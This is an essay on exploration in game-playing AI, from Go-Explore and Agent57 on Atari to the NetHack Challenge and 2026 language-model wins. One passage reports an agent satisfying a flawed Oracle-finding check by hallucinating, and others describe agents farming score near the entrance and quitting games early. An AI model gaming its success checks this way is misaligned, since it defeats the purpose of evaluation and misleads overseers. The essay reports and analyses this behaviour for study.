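The second phase trains and tests the agent with sticky actions, meaning that the game repeats the previous action 25% of the time. This imitates a human player who presses a button slightly too late or holds it too long. A memorized sequence of 20 actions, each different from the one before, would run unchanged about once in 315 attempts.

An older and weaker precaution is to make the agent do nothing for up to 30 steps at the start of each game. Enemies and objects are then in slightly different positions when the agent begins to act, but the rest of the game is still predictable, and an agent could in principle memorize all 30 versions. The scores below are averages over games played with both precautions.

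| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier agent | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore with state restoring | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore with state restoring and domain knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore with a learned return and domain knowledge | 97,728 | 20,093 |

Without domain knowledge, Go-Explore only just beat the average human on Pitfall. Domain knowledge here means that the developers defined the cells themselves. In Pitfall, a cell was a room number and a rough position. In Montezuma's Revenge, it also included the level and the keys the explorer was carrying. Short hand-written programs extracted this information from the screen. With these cells, the search found all 255 rooms of Pitfall, and the trained agent came close to the maximum of 112,000 points.

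On Montezuma's Revenge the developers also adjusted how the program chose cells. They gave extra weight to the cell with the most keys at each location and to cells with unexplored neighbours, and they made a cell ten times less likely to be chosen for every level it lay behind the furthest one. These rules encode a fair amount of a human player's knowledge of the game. The agent beat the human world record of 1.2 million points, even though the usual time limit of 400,000 frames held its score down. Without the limit, one agent frequently passed 40 million points. High scores also exposed a bug in the scoring software, which counted passing a million as a loss of a million points. Ecoffet and colleagues had to fix it before an agent could learn to go further.

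### Does restoring states change the problem?

The first announcement, in November 2018, reported results on the ordinary, predictable version of the games. Other researchers objected that the method worked because Montezuma's Revenge is deterministic (The Register, 2018). An ordinary agent has to play its way back to a distant room in every attempt. Go-Explore skips this step, which is arguably the hardest part of the game.

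The objection is strong as a point about comparisons. A 20-row version of the deep sea grid described earlier has 400 squares but about a million paths. An agent that moves at random and must start at the top every time has to hit on the one right path. A program that can save its place only has to find new squares, each one move away from a square it has already reached. Saving turns a product of small probabilities into something closer to a sum of waiting times. A score achieved with this help doesn't show that an agent without it would have made any progress.

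Ecoffet and colleagues' simplest reply was to train the second phase with sticky actions. Soon after the announcement, they reported that the agent still averaged 281,264 points on Montezuma's Revenge with domain knowledge and 33,836 without, so the final policy was not just replaying a memorized list of actions. They also argue that developers already train most agents in simulators, for cost and safety, and that practically any modern simulator can save and restore its state. In their view, ignoring this option makes the problem harder for no practical reason.

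The Go-Explore paper acknowledges a limit to restoring saved states. Suppose a robot has to cross a busy highway, and there is a safe overpass some distance away. The search can save its place after every lucky step between the cars, so it will soon find a route straight across. This route is shorter than the overpass route, so it replaces it in the archive. But the cars will be in different places next time, and perhaps no policy could cross that way reliably. The second phase would then be trying to learn something impossible.

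Their most direct answer was a version of Go-Explore that does not restore saved states. Instead, a neural network learns to travel to a cell chosen by the program. Distant goals are hard to learn, so the program gives the network each cell along the stored route in turn, with a reward of 1 for reaching each cell and 3 for the last. This agent played with sticky actions from the beginning, and it scored 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames and 20,093 on Pitfall after 10 billion.

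The same network could also guide exploration once the agent had arrived. The agent explored with random actions half of the time and used the network to head for further cells the other half. Both methods did equally well at the start of training, but by the end the network had found about four times as many new cells as random actions in both games. Once the network has learned to get past one obstacle, it can get past others of the same kind, while an agent acting at random has to find the solution again each time.

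Go-Explore can work without a simulator it can rewind, because an agent can learn to return to earlier states. But Ecoffet and colleagues tested this version only with domain knowledge, so a narrower objection remains. Each of their agents had saved states or hand-made cells, and the best had both.

The dispute matters for verifier's law because the ability to restore a saved state is a property of the practice environment, not of the check. Karpathy asks that an environment be resettable, but he means that the learner can start a new attempt. Returning to any moment of an old attempt is a much stronger condition, and neither he nor Wei lists it. Two developers could train on the same game, scored the same way, and the one who can return to saved states would have a far better chance of a first success.

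### Agent57

DeepMind published a different solution, Agent57, in 2020. It starts every attempt at the beginning of the game, uses no saved states or hand-made cells, and plays all 57 games of the standard Atari set with the same settings. It was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the average human on all of them.

Its novelty bonus has two parts. The episodic part, m, compares the current screen with a memory of the screens from the same attempt, and it is large if nothing similar is there. The memory starts empty at each new attempt. The lifelong part, α, is the prediction error from random network distillation, and it fades slowly over the whole of training. Agent57 combines them as

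i = m × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The lifelong part can multiply the bonus by up to five in places the agent has rarely seen during training, but it never reduces the bonus below m. The agent therefore still earns a bonus the first time it enters a familiar room in each attempt. This gives it a continuing reason to return to the edge of what it knows, which an agent suffering from detachment lacks. Ecoffet and colleagues doubted that bonuses that grow back would cure detachment, since the same forgetting could happen repeatedly. Agent57's results suggest that they help, at least with a very large amount of training.

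A single policy cannot easily pursue both novelty and points, so Agent57 learns a family of 32. Each trains on the game's reward plus the novelty bonus multiplied by a weight β, which differs between policies. Policies with a large β mostly explore, and those with a β near zero mostly play for points. The policies also differ in their discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004% of its value with γ = 0.99 and about 90% with γ = 0.9999. The exploring policies use lower values of γ, and the point-scoring ones use higher values.

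An earlier DeepMind agent, Never Give Up, already had such a family, but it gave every policy equal playing time. Agent57 adds a controller that picks a policy at the start of each attempt. The controller, a bandit algorithm, tracks each policy's game scores over the last 160 attempts and favours the policies that scored best or that it has tried least. On Pitfall, this would at first favour policies that avoid trouble by doing little. But the controllers that gather training data choose at random half of the time, so the exploring policies keep playing.

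Agent57 needed a great deal of play. It passed the human average on 51 games within 5 billion frames. Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall were among the six that took longer, and the last game, Skiing, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play. Skiing is difficult in a different way, because the player learns about a missed gate only at the end of the run. Ecoffet and colleagues list Agent57 at 9,352 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 18,756 on Pitfall. Its developers tested it without sticky actions, so these scores are not directly comparable with Go-Explore's. Even so, on Pitfall it scored more than twice as high as the version of Go-Explore that used no domain knowledge, and it never had to rewind the game.

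### The same scores with less play

Two years later, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, presented a successor called MEME, which passed the human average on all 57 games within 390 million frames. That is about 75 days of play instead of 41 years. These are the average scores they report:

| Agent | Frames | Sticky actions | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
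|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | 1 billion | no | 200 | 274 |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | no | 8,666 | 13,655 |
| MEME | 200 million | no | 2,863 | 574 |
| MEME | 1 billion | no | 12,437 | 46,735 |
| MEME | 1 billion | yes | 9,429 | 7,821 |

Agent57's scores are lower here than in the earlier comparison. Its developers reported the highest average it reached at any point in training, which may explain the gap.

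MEME keeps nearly the same novelty bonus as Agent57 and mainly changes how the agent learns from its experience. Agent57 used each attempt to train only the policy that had played it, while MEME trains all 32 policies on every attempt. Many agents also compute their learning targets with an older copy of the network, which keeps training stable but delays the effect of a rare reward on the agent's estimates. MEME uses the current network and prevents instability in another way. Returning to the older copy, without the new safeguard, hurt performance more than any other change Kapturowski and colleagues tested. So much of the efficiency gain came from making better use of each rare success. The researchers tuned the settings on eight games that included Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, so results on those two games are not an entirely independent test.

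The last score in the table, MEME's 7,821 points on Pitfall with sticky actions, is an average over five runs. It is above the human average, but the standard deviation between the runs was 16,816, more than twice their average. Five runs can differ that much only if one of them earned almost all the points, unless some had large negative scores. The figures would fit one run with about 38,000 points and four with about 300. If so, most runs still had not learned to play Pitfall after a billion frames, and one run that found the treasures lifted the average above the human level. Kapturowski and colleagues attribute the slow progress on such games to the very large number of attempts an agent may need before it produces anything useful to learn from.

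### Letting a language model choose where to return

Go-Explore's best results depended on people deciding what counts as a new place and which places looked promising. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) uses a large language model for these judgments, including which saved state to return to, instead of hand-written rules like the extra weight for keys. A model trained on a lot of text about games and puzzles may recognize a promising situation in a task for which nobody has written rules.

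The method still assumes that the program can restore a saved state. The paper suggests that one could drop this assumption by training a policy to return to that state, or by giving the model a record of its last route there to follow.

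## The 2021 NetHack Challenge: hand-written bots against trained agents

The rooms in the two Atari games are the same in every attempt, so an agent that finds a route to the first key can reuse it. NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, builds a new dungeon each time, so an agent can't memorize a route. In a public NetHack competition in 2021, hand-written programs played much better than agents that had learned from reward, but no entry of either kind won a game.

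### How the game works

NetHack displays its world as text characters and is turn-based, so quick reactions don't matter. The player has to descend through more than 50 levels, take the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom and carry it back out of the dungeon. The player then has to get through five very difficult final levels and offer the Amulet to a god on the last one, which players call ascending.

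The player sees only part of the current level and has to search for hidden doors and passages. The game also shuffles the appearance of many items, so potions that look the same can heal in one game and harm in the next. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 450 items and 580 types of monster, many of which have their own rules. Medusa, for example, lives on an island far down in the dungeon, and her gaze kills instantly. The hero can block it by covering their eyes with a towel or reflect it with a mirror. Death is permanent, so a player who learns this by dying has to start again with a new hero in a new dungeon.

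Expert wins usually take tens of thousands of turns, and other wins can take hundreds of thousands. A player with a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a fatal mistake on each turn has about a 0.7% chance of surviving 50,000 turns (0.9999^50,000). If that risk were a tenth as large, the chance of surviving would be about 61%. People rarely win either. *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) reports that about 0.96% of games on a popular public server in January 2024 ended in a win.

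### A fast simulator and its first agents

Küttler and colleagues built the NetHack Learning Environment so that researchers could train agents on the full game. It ran about 14,400 steps a second on a laptop, 16 times as many as Montezuma's Revenge did.

Küttler and colleagues would call NetHack solved once an agent could win ten games in a row, with random heroes in dungeons it had never seen. They thought this was out of reach for the foreseeable future, so they recommended comparing agents by the in-game score in the meantime. Early in the game, most points come from killing monsters and reaching deeper levels.

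Küttler and colleagues also defined smaller tasks and trained agents on each for a billion steps. These agents could only move, search, kick and eat, so they could not have offered the Amulet even if they had reached the end. The easiest task was to find the stairs down from the first level. Agents playing a monk found them in 77% of games and learned to kick in locked doors on the way. The stairs occasionally appear close to the hero, and the researchers suggest that these easy dungeons help agents learn skills for the harder ones.

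Another task gave a reward of 1,000 for reaching the Oracle, a character found somewhere from the fifth to the ninth level. This task is never as easy as reaching stairs that are next to the hero on the first level. Only one agent, playing a valkyrie, found the Oracle, and it did so by luck. Random network distillation (RND), the novelty bonus that had worked well on Montezuma's Revenge, did not help.

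On the score task, the results depended heavily on the type of hero:

| Hero | Average score, no bonus | Average score with RND |
|---|---|---|
| Monk | 748 | 780 |
| Valkyrie | 573 | 647 |
| Wizard | 314 | 352 |
| Tourist | 11 | 219 |

In NetHack, the novelty bonus helped most characters a little and the tourist, who starts out very weak, a lot. But agents trained on the bonus alone made no significant progress through the dungeon, whereas such agents had found more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. Küttler and colleagues suspect that novelty is a poor guide in NetHack because almost everything an agent meets is new. Having a new dungeon each game can't be the whole reason, since the bonus alone also failed when they used the same dungeon every time.

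### The competition

The NetHack Challenge ran from June to October 2021 as part of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The rules allowed any method, with or without machine learning, and any amount of training. Each game started with a random hero, and the organisers stopped it after a million steps or 30 minutes, according to AIcrowd's *neurips 2021 nethack challenge*, the official competition page. Four tracks shared $20,000 in prizes: best overall agent, best agent with a neural network, best without one, and best from an academic or independent team.

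*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents were ranked by number of wins, then median score, then mean score. The 483 registered entrants sent in 631 submissions. In the final round, teams could submit three versions of their agent, each of which played 4,096 games.

Symbolic agents, meaning programs with hand-written rules and no neural network, took the first three places. The best of them, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300. That was nearly three times the median of RAPH, the best entry in the neural track, which also relied heavily on hand-written rules. Even so, the trained agents' median was almost five times that of the 2020 baseline.

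No agent came close to winning. Winning games by humans average 6.98 million points, over a thousand times AutoAscend's median. AutoAscend did much better with strong heroes such as valkyries, about 1 in 20 of which scored more than 30,000.

The organisers' report, NetHack Challenge, records more than half a million games without a win. If the average chance of winning had been as high as 1 in 170,000, the probability of 500,000 games without a win would have been only about 5%. Training on wins alone would therefore have given these agents practically nothing to learn from.

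### How AutoAscend worked

AutoAscend has two parts. One reads the screen and records everything the program has learned during the game, including the layout of earlier levels, the contents of bags and which monsters are peaceful. The other decides what to do, using routines that its developers called strategies. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) identifies 11 main strategies in the code and a controller that chooses among them at every step. A more urgent strategy can interrupt another, so the program switches from exploring to fighting if a monster appears, and to healing if the hero is badly hurt.

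In a fight, AutoAscend scores each of 34 possible actions and takes the best one. The actions are moving, striking, shooting and using a wand in each of eight directions, plus waiting and writing a protective word on the floor. Its developers took the damage calculations from NetHack's source code and a wiki written by players.

Three rules for food made a significant difference, especially for heroes who are poor fighters:

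1. Eat fresh and safe corpses until the hero is full.
2. If there are none, and the hero is hungry, eat carried rations.
3. If the hero is fainting from hunger, pray for help, but never within 500 turns of the last prayer.

According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), AutoAscend kept its hero on the first level until experience level 8, then went down quickly. This cautious plan protects a weak hero, but food is limited on the first level. In 32% of AutoAscend's games, the hero had fainted from lack of food when the game ended.

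AutoAscend's lead shows that much better play was possible with the same game, controls and limits. It does not by itself contradict a claim about how easily AI can be trained, because AutoAscend learned none of its strategy from reward. According to the organisers, both winning symbolic teams had planned to enter the neural track but switched because hand-written rules worked better for them.

### What a learner would have to find by chance

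Low-level monsters generally won't attack a hero who stands on the word "Elbereth". To write it, the player gives the engrave command and then types the word one letter at a time, using keys that do other things elsewhere in the game, such as "e" for eat, "r" for read and "t" for throw. The challenge allowed 113 different key actions, so an agent that chose among them at random would type the eight letters in order about once in 27 quadrillion tries. A half-written word brings no reward. A person who has read the wiki can program the whole sequence in a few minutes.

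Prayer is difficult for another reason. It can save a starving hero, but an agent that prays at random will mostly do so when the hero needs no help or has prayed too recently, and the angered god may kill the hero. The agent therefore learns early to avoid praying, much as an agent in Pitfall learns from early penalties to stand still.

Other behaviours help only much later. AutoAscend identifies unknown items by comparing shop prices with a list of known prices. It tests unknown wands by engraving with them, and it dips long swords into fountains to obtain Excalibur, a powerful magic sword. The score does not reward any of these steps. Even an agent that happened to get Excalibur would have to connect many later victories with dipping a sword into a fountain long before.

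AutoAscend's most elaborate knowledge was not necessarily its most useful. Its developers wrote a solver for Sokoban, a set of levels where the hero has to push boulders into place and one wrong push can spoil the puzzle. In a sample of 4,300 games, Piterbarg and colleagues found that the bot used all of its main strategies except this one. On average it reached only about the third level of the dungeon, so most of its points must have come from more ordinary knowledge about fighting, eating and staying out of danger.

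### How the teams trained the neural agents

RAPH used a neural network only for fighting. Hand-written code handled exploring, eating and equipment, and passed control to the network when a monster came near. The network chose among 19 actions, including a ready-made one that wrote "Elbereth".

To train the network, the team cut out every part of the game without a hostile monster in view and joined the remaining fragments, so that one fight followed directly after another. This made learning easier because fights are short and often end in points. The hand-written code got the hero to each fight, so the network never had to learn how to find monsters or stay fed.

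KakaoBrain, which came second in the neural track, trained its agent from scratch. Each policy played 10 billion steps, on machines with 16 graphics processors in total. At 100,000 steps per game, which would be short for a win, that would allow only 100,000 games. The team also trained special policies for five of the weaker heroes and gave them extra rewards for playing in character. For example, the healer earned rewards for regaining health, and the wizard for killing monsters with spells.

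The third-place team was called Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, although its agent was not a language model. The agent's network took as input a small colour image of the dungeon, the game's messages and the hero's vital statistics. After less than a day of training on a single graphics card, the agent scored about 700 on average, compared with about 400 for the organisers' baseline. Its developers said training was slow partly because the agent often got stuck exploring menus.

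Among these three entries, teams that had written more by hand finished higher. Three entries are too few to prove much, but the order fits the organisers' explanation. They thought the symbolic programs did well because people could easily give them long-term strategies and a reliable memory, neither of which deep reinforcement learning had solved.

### Did the score mislead the agents?

The score was a proxy for winning, but it rewarded habits that do not lead to a win. Monsters keep appearing on every level, so an agent can collect points for a long time near the entrance. Hambro and colleagues found that several entries deliberately stayed on the first level. Some also quit games once they had enough points, to save time for the remaining ones. The best neural entry ended 46% of its games this way.

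*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, a blog post for the 2026 ICLR conference, goes further, arguing that because the number of available points has no limit, an agent that maximizes them perfectly would never finish the game. That argument assumes unlimited time, but the challenge stopped every game after a million steps. Since winning games average nearly 7 million points, an agent able to win would probably have scored more by doing so than by fighting weak monsters on the upper levels.

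The post instead proposes the "scout" reward, which gives a point for each new dungeon square the agent sees. In its tests, agents trained this way got significantly further than agents trained on the score. In the 2020 experiments, however, monks reached about the same depth with either reward, a little over level 5 on average. These monks also got deeper than AutoAscend usually did, though they were far weaker players. An agent can reach level 5 by running for the stairs, but a weak hero soon dies there.

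A misleading score can help explain why trained agents did not learn to win, but not why they lost to AutoAscend, because the organisers compared both on score. The neural teams had trained their agents directly for points, and even the best of them got only about a third as many as AutoAscend.

Verifier's law does not easily explain this result. A NetHack score is objective, instant and continuous, and even a beginner earns some points. Wei could reply that the score fails his fourth condition, low noise, because it does not reliably track progress toward winning. That reply works if the task is winning, but the score is a nearly perfect check on the task of getting a high score. The agents earned their first points easily, then improved more slowly because further gains depended on behaviours they almost never tried.

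### Did the interface hide the game?

Another possibility is that the agents could not see what they needed. ICLR Blogposts shows that the usual network designs hide much of the game from the agent. Many agents cannot see menus or tell when one is open, so they may press a key to move and select a menu item instead. Most also cannot see the hero's inventory, which they need to throw something, because they have to match a letter in the game's prompt to an item.

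The post's agent also sees the text of menus and the inventory, and it can pick "option 1" or "option 2" instead of working out the right letter. These changes made a clear difference in small test levels, including one where the agent had to pick up the correct gem from a pile of two and another where it had to notice which magic ring it was wearing before choosing an enemy. On the full game, all the changes together produced only a "modest" improvement in the scout reward.

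Better access to the game makes useful actions more likely without changing how anyone checks the result. But it probably explains only part of the gap. The learning environment gave everyone the same output, and AutoAscend had to extract this information from it. KakaoBrain had already given its network the hero's items and spells and separated choosing an action from choosing an item, but its agent still finished behind the three best hand-written programs.

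The time limits explain even less, because most of AutoAscend's games ended near the top of the dungeon and more time would hardly have helped it reach the Amulet.

### Two bots that had already won

A program called BotHack won NetHack on 25 January 2015, according to its developer's log and NetHack Wiki's *Bot* page, so ICLR Blogposts is wrong to state that no non-human agent had ever won. Hambro and colleagues claim only that no bot they knew of had won version 3.6.6, the one used in the challenge. Ryan, Khan and Wilson, whose own program won in 2026, count two earlier winning bots, both on older versions, and also mention a win by the language model GPT-6 Astra (*Beating the frontier on NetHack*).

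BotHack was also hand-written, and its win came after months of work, according to krajj7's log in *BotHack*. In April 2014 a first version ran around the opening level until it starved. By October the program could finish the game if krajj7 used NetHack's debugging mode to give the hero overpowered equipment. In December it regularly reached the castle, deep in the dungeon, without such help, but still died before the end.

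The last thing krajj7 added was pudding farming. A black pudding is a monster that splits in two when the hero hits it with an iron weapon. A patient player can keep splitting and killing puddings to gain experience and items, which makes the later fights much easier. BotHack won as soon as it could do this, and slightly modified versions won twice more that June. NetHack's developers later removed the trick, so entrants in the 2021 challenge could not use it.

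The second bot, SWAGGINZZZ, won in 2019 by predicting the game's random events. NetHack's dice rolls come from a formula that starts from one of about 4.3 billion numbers, called seeds. Its makers chose to play a tourist, who starts with random amounts of gold, darts and food. They calculated the starting equipment for every seed and stored the results in a table of about 100 gigabytes. At the start of a game on the public server, they looked up the tourist's equipment in the table, found the seed and ran an identical game on their own computers.

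pellsson, in *SWAGGINZZZ*, explains what the program did next. It divided the game into phases, such as getting a wish from a fountain. For each phase it made a copy of the running game and tried a simple series of moves there. If the attempt failed, it discarded the copy, shifted the random numbers by one and tried again. Walking into a wall did this without using any game time. When an attempt succeeded, the program kept that result and went on to the next phase.

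One of the makers played the opening, also on a copy, to get the hero to a suitable fountain. The program then won in 2,087 turns, and the whole game took 7 minutes and 15 seconds. Its moves could be very crude. On the level with the Amulet, it had the hero make a fixed series of jumps without checking the state of the game, which failed repeatedly before it worked.

This is state restoring, the same aid that Go-Explore used on Atari. Küttler and colleagues had argued that Go-Explore was unsuitable for NetHack because each game has a new dungeon. SWAGGINZZZ avoided this problem by copying the game it was playing, so it could return to a saved moment in the same dungeon as often as it needed. The learning environment's rules allow saved games during training, but in tests they forbid both saved games and any manipulation of the random numbers.

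## NetHack from 2022 to 2026: imitation, language models and the first wins

In 2021 AutoAscend, a program built on hand-written knowledge of NetHack, played far better than any agent trained with the game's points as its reward. Much of the later work tried to give learning systems some of that knowledge. A language model won the game in September 2026, and by November a search program could take minutes to find a winning sequence of moves for most dungeons. Neither was an agent trained from scratch on the game's own rewards.

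### Copying a bot and copying people

In 2022 Hambro and colleagues released *Dungeons and Data*, a set of NetHack recordings in two parts. One part holds 1.5 million games that people played on a public server, about 10 billion steps. The other holds 100,000 games played by the bot AutoAscend, about 3 billion steps. The human recordings show the screen but not the keys pressed, a problem DeepMind's researchers also had to work around when they used YouTube videos. AutoAscend's recordings include the keys, so a network can learn to predict which key the bot pressed next.

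This is imitation learning, and it avoids the problem of the first success. The update uses the policy-gradient formula, but takes the actions from the recordings and sets R(i) to 1 for every game. The agent can learn from every step, even if it would lose every game it played itself.

In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg and colleagues improved on plain copying by recording which strategy AutoAscend was using at each step and training their network to predict the strategy as well as the key. Their best agent's median score was 127% higher than that of earlier fully neural agents when trained on recordings alone, and 25% higher with further practice in the game. This closed only part of the gap to AutoAscend, and they found that larger networks and more data would not close the rest.

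One likely reason is that AutoAscend bases its decisions partly on information it has stored about the game, which does not appear on the screen. A copying agent also makes mistakes that AutoAscend would not, which lead to situations that the recordings rarely cover. Even a perfect copy would only have been as good as AutoAscend, which never came close to winning.

### Motif: a reward from a language model

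Recordings show what a player did but not why it was a good idea. People have written a great deal about the reasons, and language models have been trained on much of that writing. In 2024 Klissarov and colleagues used this knowledge in a method called Motif, without having a language model play. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), they distilled a language model's judgments of progress in NetHack into a reward, then trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on it.

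Motif shows the language model two short messages from the game and asks which one is the better sign. It might prefer a message about finding a hidden passage, say, to one about bumping into a wall. After many such comparisons, a smaller network learns to give each message a number r that fits the model's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

For example, if r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 0, the formula predicts that the language model will choose A about 88% of the time. During training, the agent earns a reward based on r whenever a message appears, and the developers can add this to the game's own reward.

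Like a novelty bonus, Motif's reward gives the agent feedback long before it completes a task. But almost everything in NetHack is new to an agent, and a language model can help pick out the new things that matter. An agent trained on Motif's reward alone even scored more points than one trained directly on points, though the score was the official check for both.

Klissarov and colleagues also tried finding the Oracle, a task only one agent had managed in the experiments of 2020. Motif's agent passed the task in an unintended way. When a NetHack hero hallucinates, monsters appear as other, randomly chosen characters. The agent learned to eat a hallucinogenic corpse and stay close to a monster until it happened to look like the Oracle. The program that judged success counted this as finding the Oracle because it checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the hero.

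According to *AI Finds A Way*, the developers suspected that the language model's preferences had made the agent a better explorer, which exposed it to rarer parts of the game. The flaw in the check had been there since 2020, but the agents of that time explored too little to run into it. This makes it harder to decide in advance whether a task is verifiable, because a check can look reliable for years if no agent explores enough to reveal its flaws.

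### How BALROG measures progress

By 2024 language models could try to play NetHack themselves. The in-game score was a poor way to compare them, since people have won with anything from a few hundred thousand to several million points. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), which tests language models in six game environments, therefore introduced a new measure based on the human recordings in *Dungeons and Data*.

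For each dungeon level d, let f(d) be the share of people who won after getting that deep. For each experience level x, which rises as the hero kills monsters, let g(x) be the share who won after getting that strong. An agent that reaches dungeon level d and experience level x has

progression = max( f(d), g(x) )

Progression runs from 0% at the start of the game to 100% for a win. A progression of 10% means that people who got equally far won about one game in ten. The agent's own chance of winning can be lower, because a language model that runs down several flights of stairs with a hero too weak to survive there gets the same credit as a person who prepared for the descent.

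Paglieri and colleagues tested 13 models, each of which chose its next action based on the last 16 observations. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, averaging 1.57%, and seven models averaged exactly zero. Missing information about the rules explained only part of the failure, because a model that can state a rule may still fail to apply it at the one moment in thousands when it matters. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly described rotten food as very dangerous when asked.

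Scores rose quickly after that. In January 2026 Kenny, a blogger and long-time NetHack player who had never won, published Glyphbox, a harness. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and carries out its actions. Glyphbox gave models commands for finding a path and exploring automatically, and let them keep notes. The best game with GPT-5.2 reached 12.56%.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went further with a harness that contains almost no knowledge of NetHack. The harness writes every observation and action to a log file, which the model searches with ordinary programming tools. In one experiment, each agent played five games in a row from the same random seed and kept its log between games, so some of what it learned about the dungeon could still apply in the next game.

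| Model and harness | Progression | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, BALROG's own harness | 1.57% | average of 5 games |
| GPT-5.2, Glyphbox | 12.56% | best of 37 games |
| GPT-6 Astra, BALROG's own harness | 20.61% | best of 5 games |
| GPT-5.6, PRO-LONG | 25.66% | best first game of 10 agents |
| GPT-5.6, PRO-LONG with memory | 40.8% | best game of 10 agents with 5 games each |

The table exaggerates the trend, because it compares an average with the best of many games. For a fairer comparison, Fox and colleagues also ran the memory experiment without the log, since the best of five games will usually beat the first even if an agent learns nothing. After five games, the average best progression was 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. With Kimi, a Chinese model, the figures were 11.3% and 5.1%. These agents were learning from failed games, and they could do so without any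 reward because a written record of a death contains much more information than a reward of zero.

### Fewer decisions with ready-made skills

Glyphbox's commands suggest another reason for the improvement. If a harness can walk the hero across a room by itself, the model has fewer chances to make a mistake. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* with CodeHack, a library of 78 skills, which are small Python programs for tasks such as exploring a level, fighting at close range, leaving a shop or escaping in an emergency. They compared 14 language models under three conditions: only single game commands, only the skills, or both.

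| Average over 14 models | Single commands | Both | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Score | 84 | 291 | 318 |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games with skills and in 3% without them, though the game and its check were the same. Agents with skills also called the language model about a fifth as often, which helps because each call is a chance to make a mistake. If a model makes the right choice 95% of the time, it gets 50 choices in a row right in about 8% of attempts, but 10 in a row in about 60%.

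Skills fail in situations their programmers did not foresee. In one game, GPT-5 was trapped in a vault with a guard who wanted it to drop its gold, and CodeHack had no skill for that. The model could also use single commands, so it dropped the gold, walked out and went back to using skills. Adding single commands costs more per game and on average did not improve progression, although it made agents less dependent on any one group of skills.

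Cupiał and colleagues then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B, by reinforcement learning on the game score. In some runs, the models first learned to imitate 1,024 games played by a larger model, Gemma-4-31B, which also used skills.

| Training | Llama progression | Llama score | Qwen progression | Qwen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single commands, untrained | 0.12% | 22 | 0.29% | 36 |
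| Single commands, reinforcement learning | 1.54% | 203 | 1.94% | 335 |
| Skills, untrained | 1.59% | 178 | 1.49% | 216 |
| Skills, reinforcement learning | 3.45% | 550 | 4.36% | 675 |
| Skills, imitation only | 3.49% | 542 | 3.41% | 626 |
| Skills, imitation then reinforcement learning | 4.46% | 831 | 5.25% | 1,016 |

With the same number of training updates, the models that used skills gained 7.2 times as many dungeon levels as those that used single commands. This comparison somewhat favours skills, because one skill can carry out many game commands, which means each update covered more play. But the models that used skills also learned faster per hour of training.

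Copying the larger model helped Llama about as much as reinforcement learning alone, and combining the two worked best for both models. Demonstrations and trial and error evidently taught them partly different things. Qwen learned to collect points near the entrance, a habit the score had also encouraged in 2021. After training with single commands, it scored more points than the untrained version with skills, but reached only dungeon level 1.54 on average, compared with 2.45 for the untrained version.

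Even the best of these agents averaged about 1,000 points, while AutoAscend's median in the competition was 5,300. Cupiał and colleagues state that their results do not come close to solving NetHack, and suggest that a better agent might write the skills it lacks.

### GPT-6 Astra wins

*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won the game on 21 September 2026. As far as Kenny could determine, this was the first recorded win by a language-model agent. The model played version 3.6.7 on a public server as a dwarven valkyrie and won after 37,140 turns. This was its third attempt, and it had come fairly close on its first.

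In January Kenny had believed that a language model would need a handcrafted harness to win. This time GPT-6 Astra wrote the harness, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. The model played through a text terminal and could send several commands at once. Helper programs handled tedious parts of the game, and the model kept its notes in files instead of in one long conversation. It could also consult outside information, including NetHack's source code.

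On BALROG, the same model had reached 20.61% in its best game, with only recent observations and no tools. The harness and the source code probably account for much of the difference. Playing a valkyrie must have helped too, since valkyries are strong fighters and were among AutoAscend's most successful heroes.

One win in three games gives only a rough estimate of the model's win rate. But if that rate had been 0.96%, the rate for people on a popular server in early 2024, the chance of at least one win in three games would have been only about 3%. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure suggests, because Kenny probably would not have written the post without a win, and other people may have tried and failed without saying so. Ryan and colleagues, who published their own result two months later, describe the wins by earlier bots and by GPT-6 Astra as narrow escapes that depended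 on lucky seeds and beginner-friendly heroes.

### Searching many branches of one game

Ryan and colleagues work at Antithesis, a company that tests software by trying enormous numbers of different inputs. Its system runs a program inside a simulated computer where everything can be repeated exactly. By November 2026 it could find a way to win NetHack within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds, and half of those searches took less than two minutes. Ryan and colleagues say this works for any type of hero. These are clock times, however, and the system can run many branches at once.

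A person or a language model on a public server plays a game from start to finish and can't return to an earlier save. If the game has 40 dangerous stretches and the hero survives each with probability p, the chance of winning is p^40. A search that saves the game before each stretch and reloads when the hero dies needs an average of 1/p tries per stretch, or 40/p in total.

| Chance of surviving each stretch | Playing whole games: one win in about | Searching: stretches played |
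|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8 games | 42 |
| 80% | 7,500 games | 50 |
| 50% | 1.1 trillion games | 80 |

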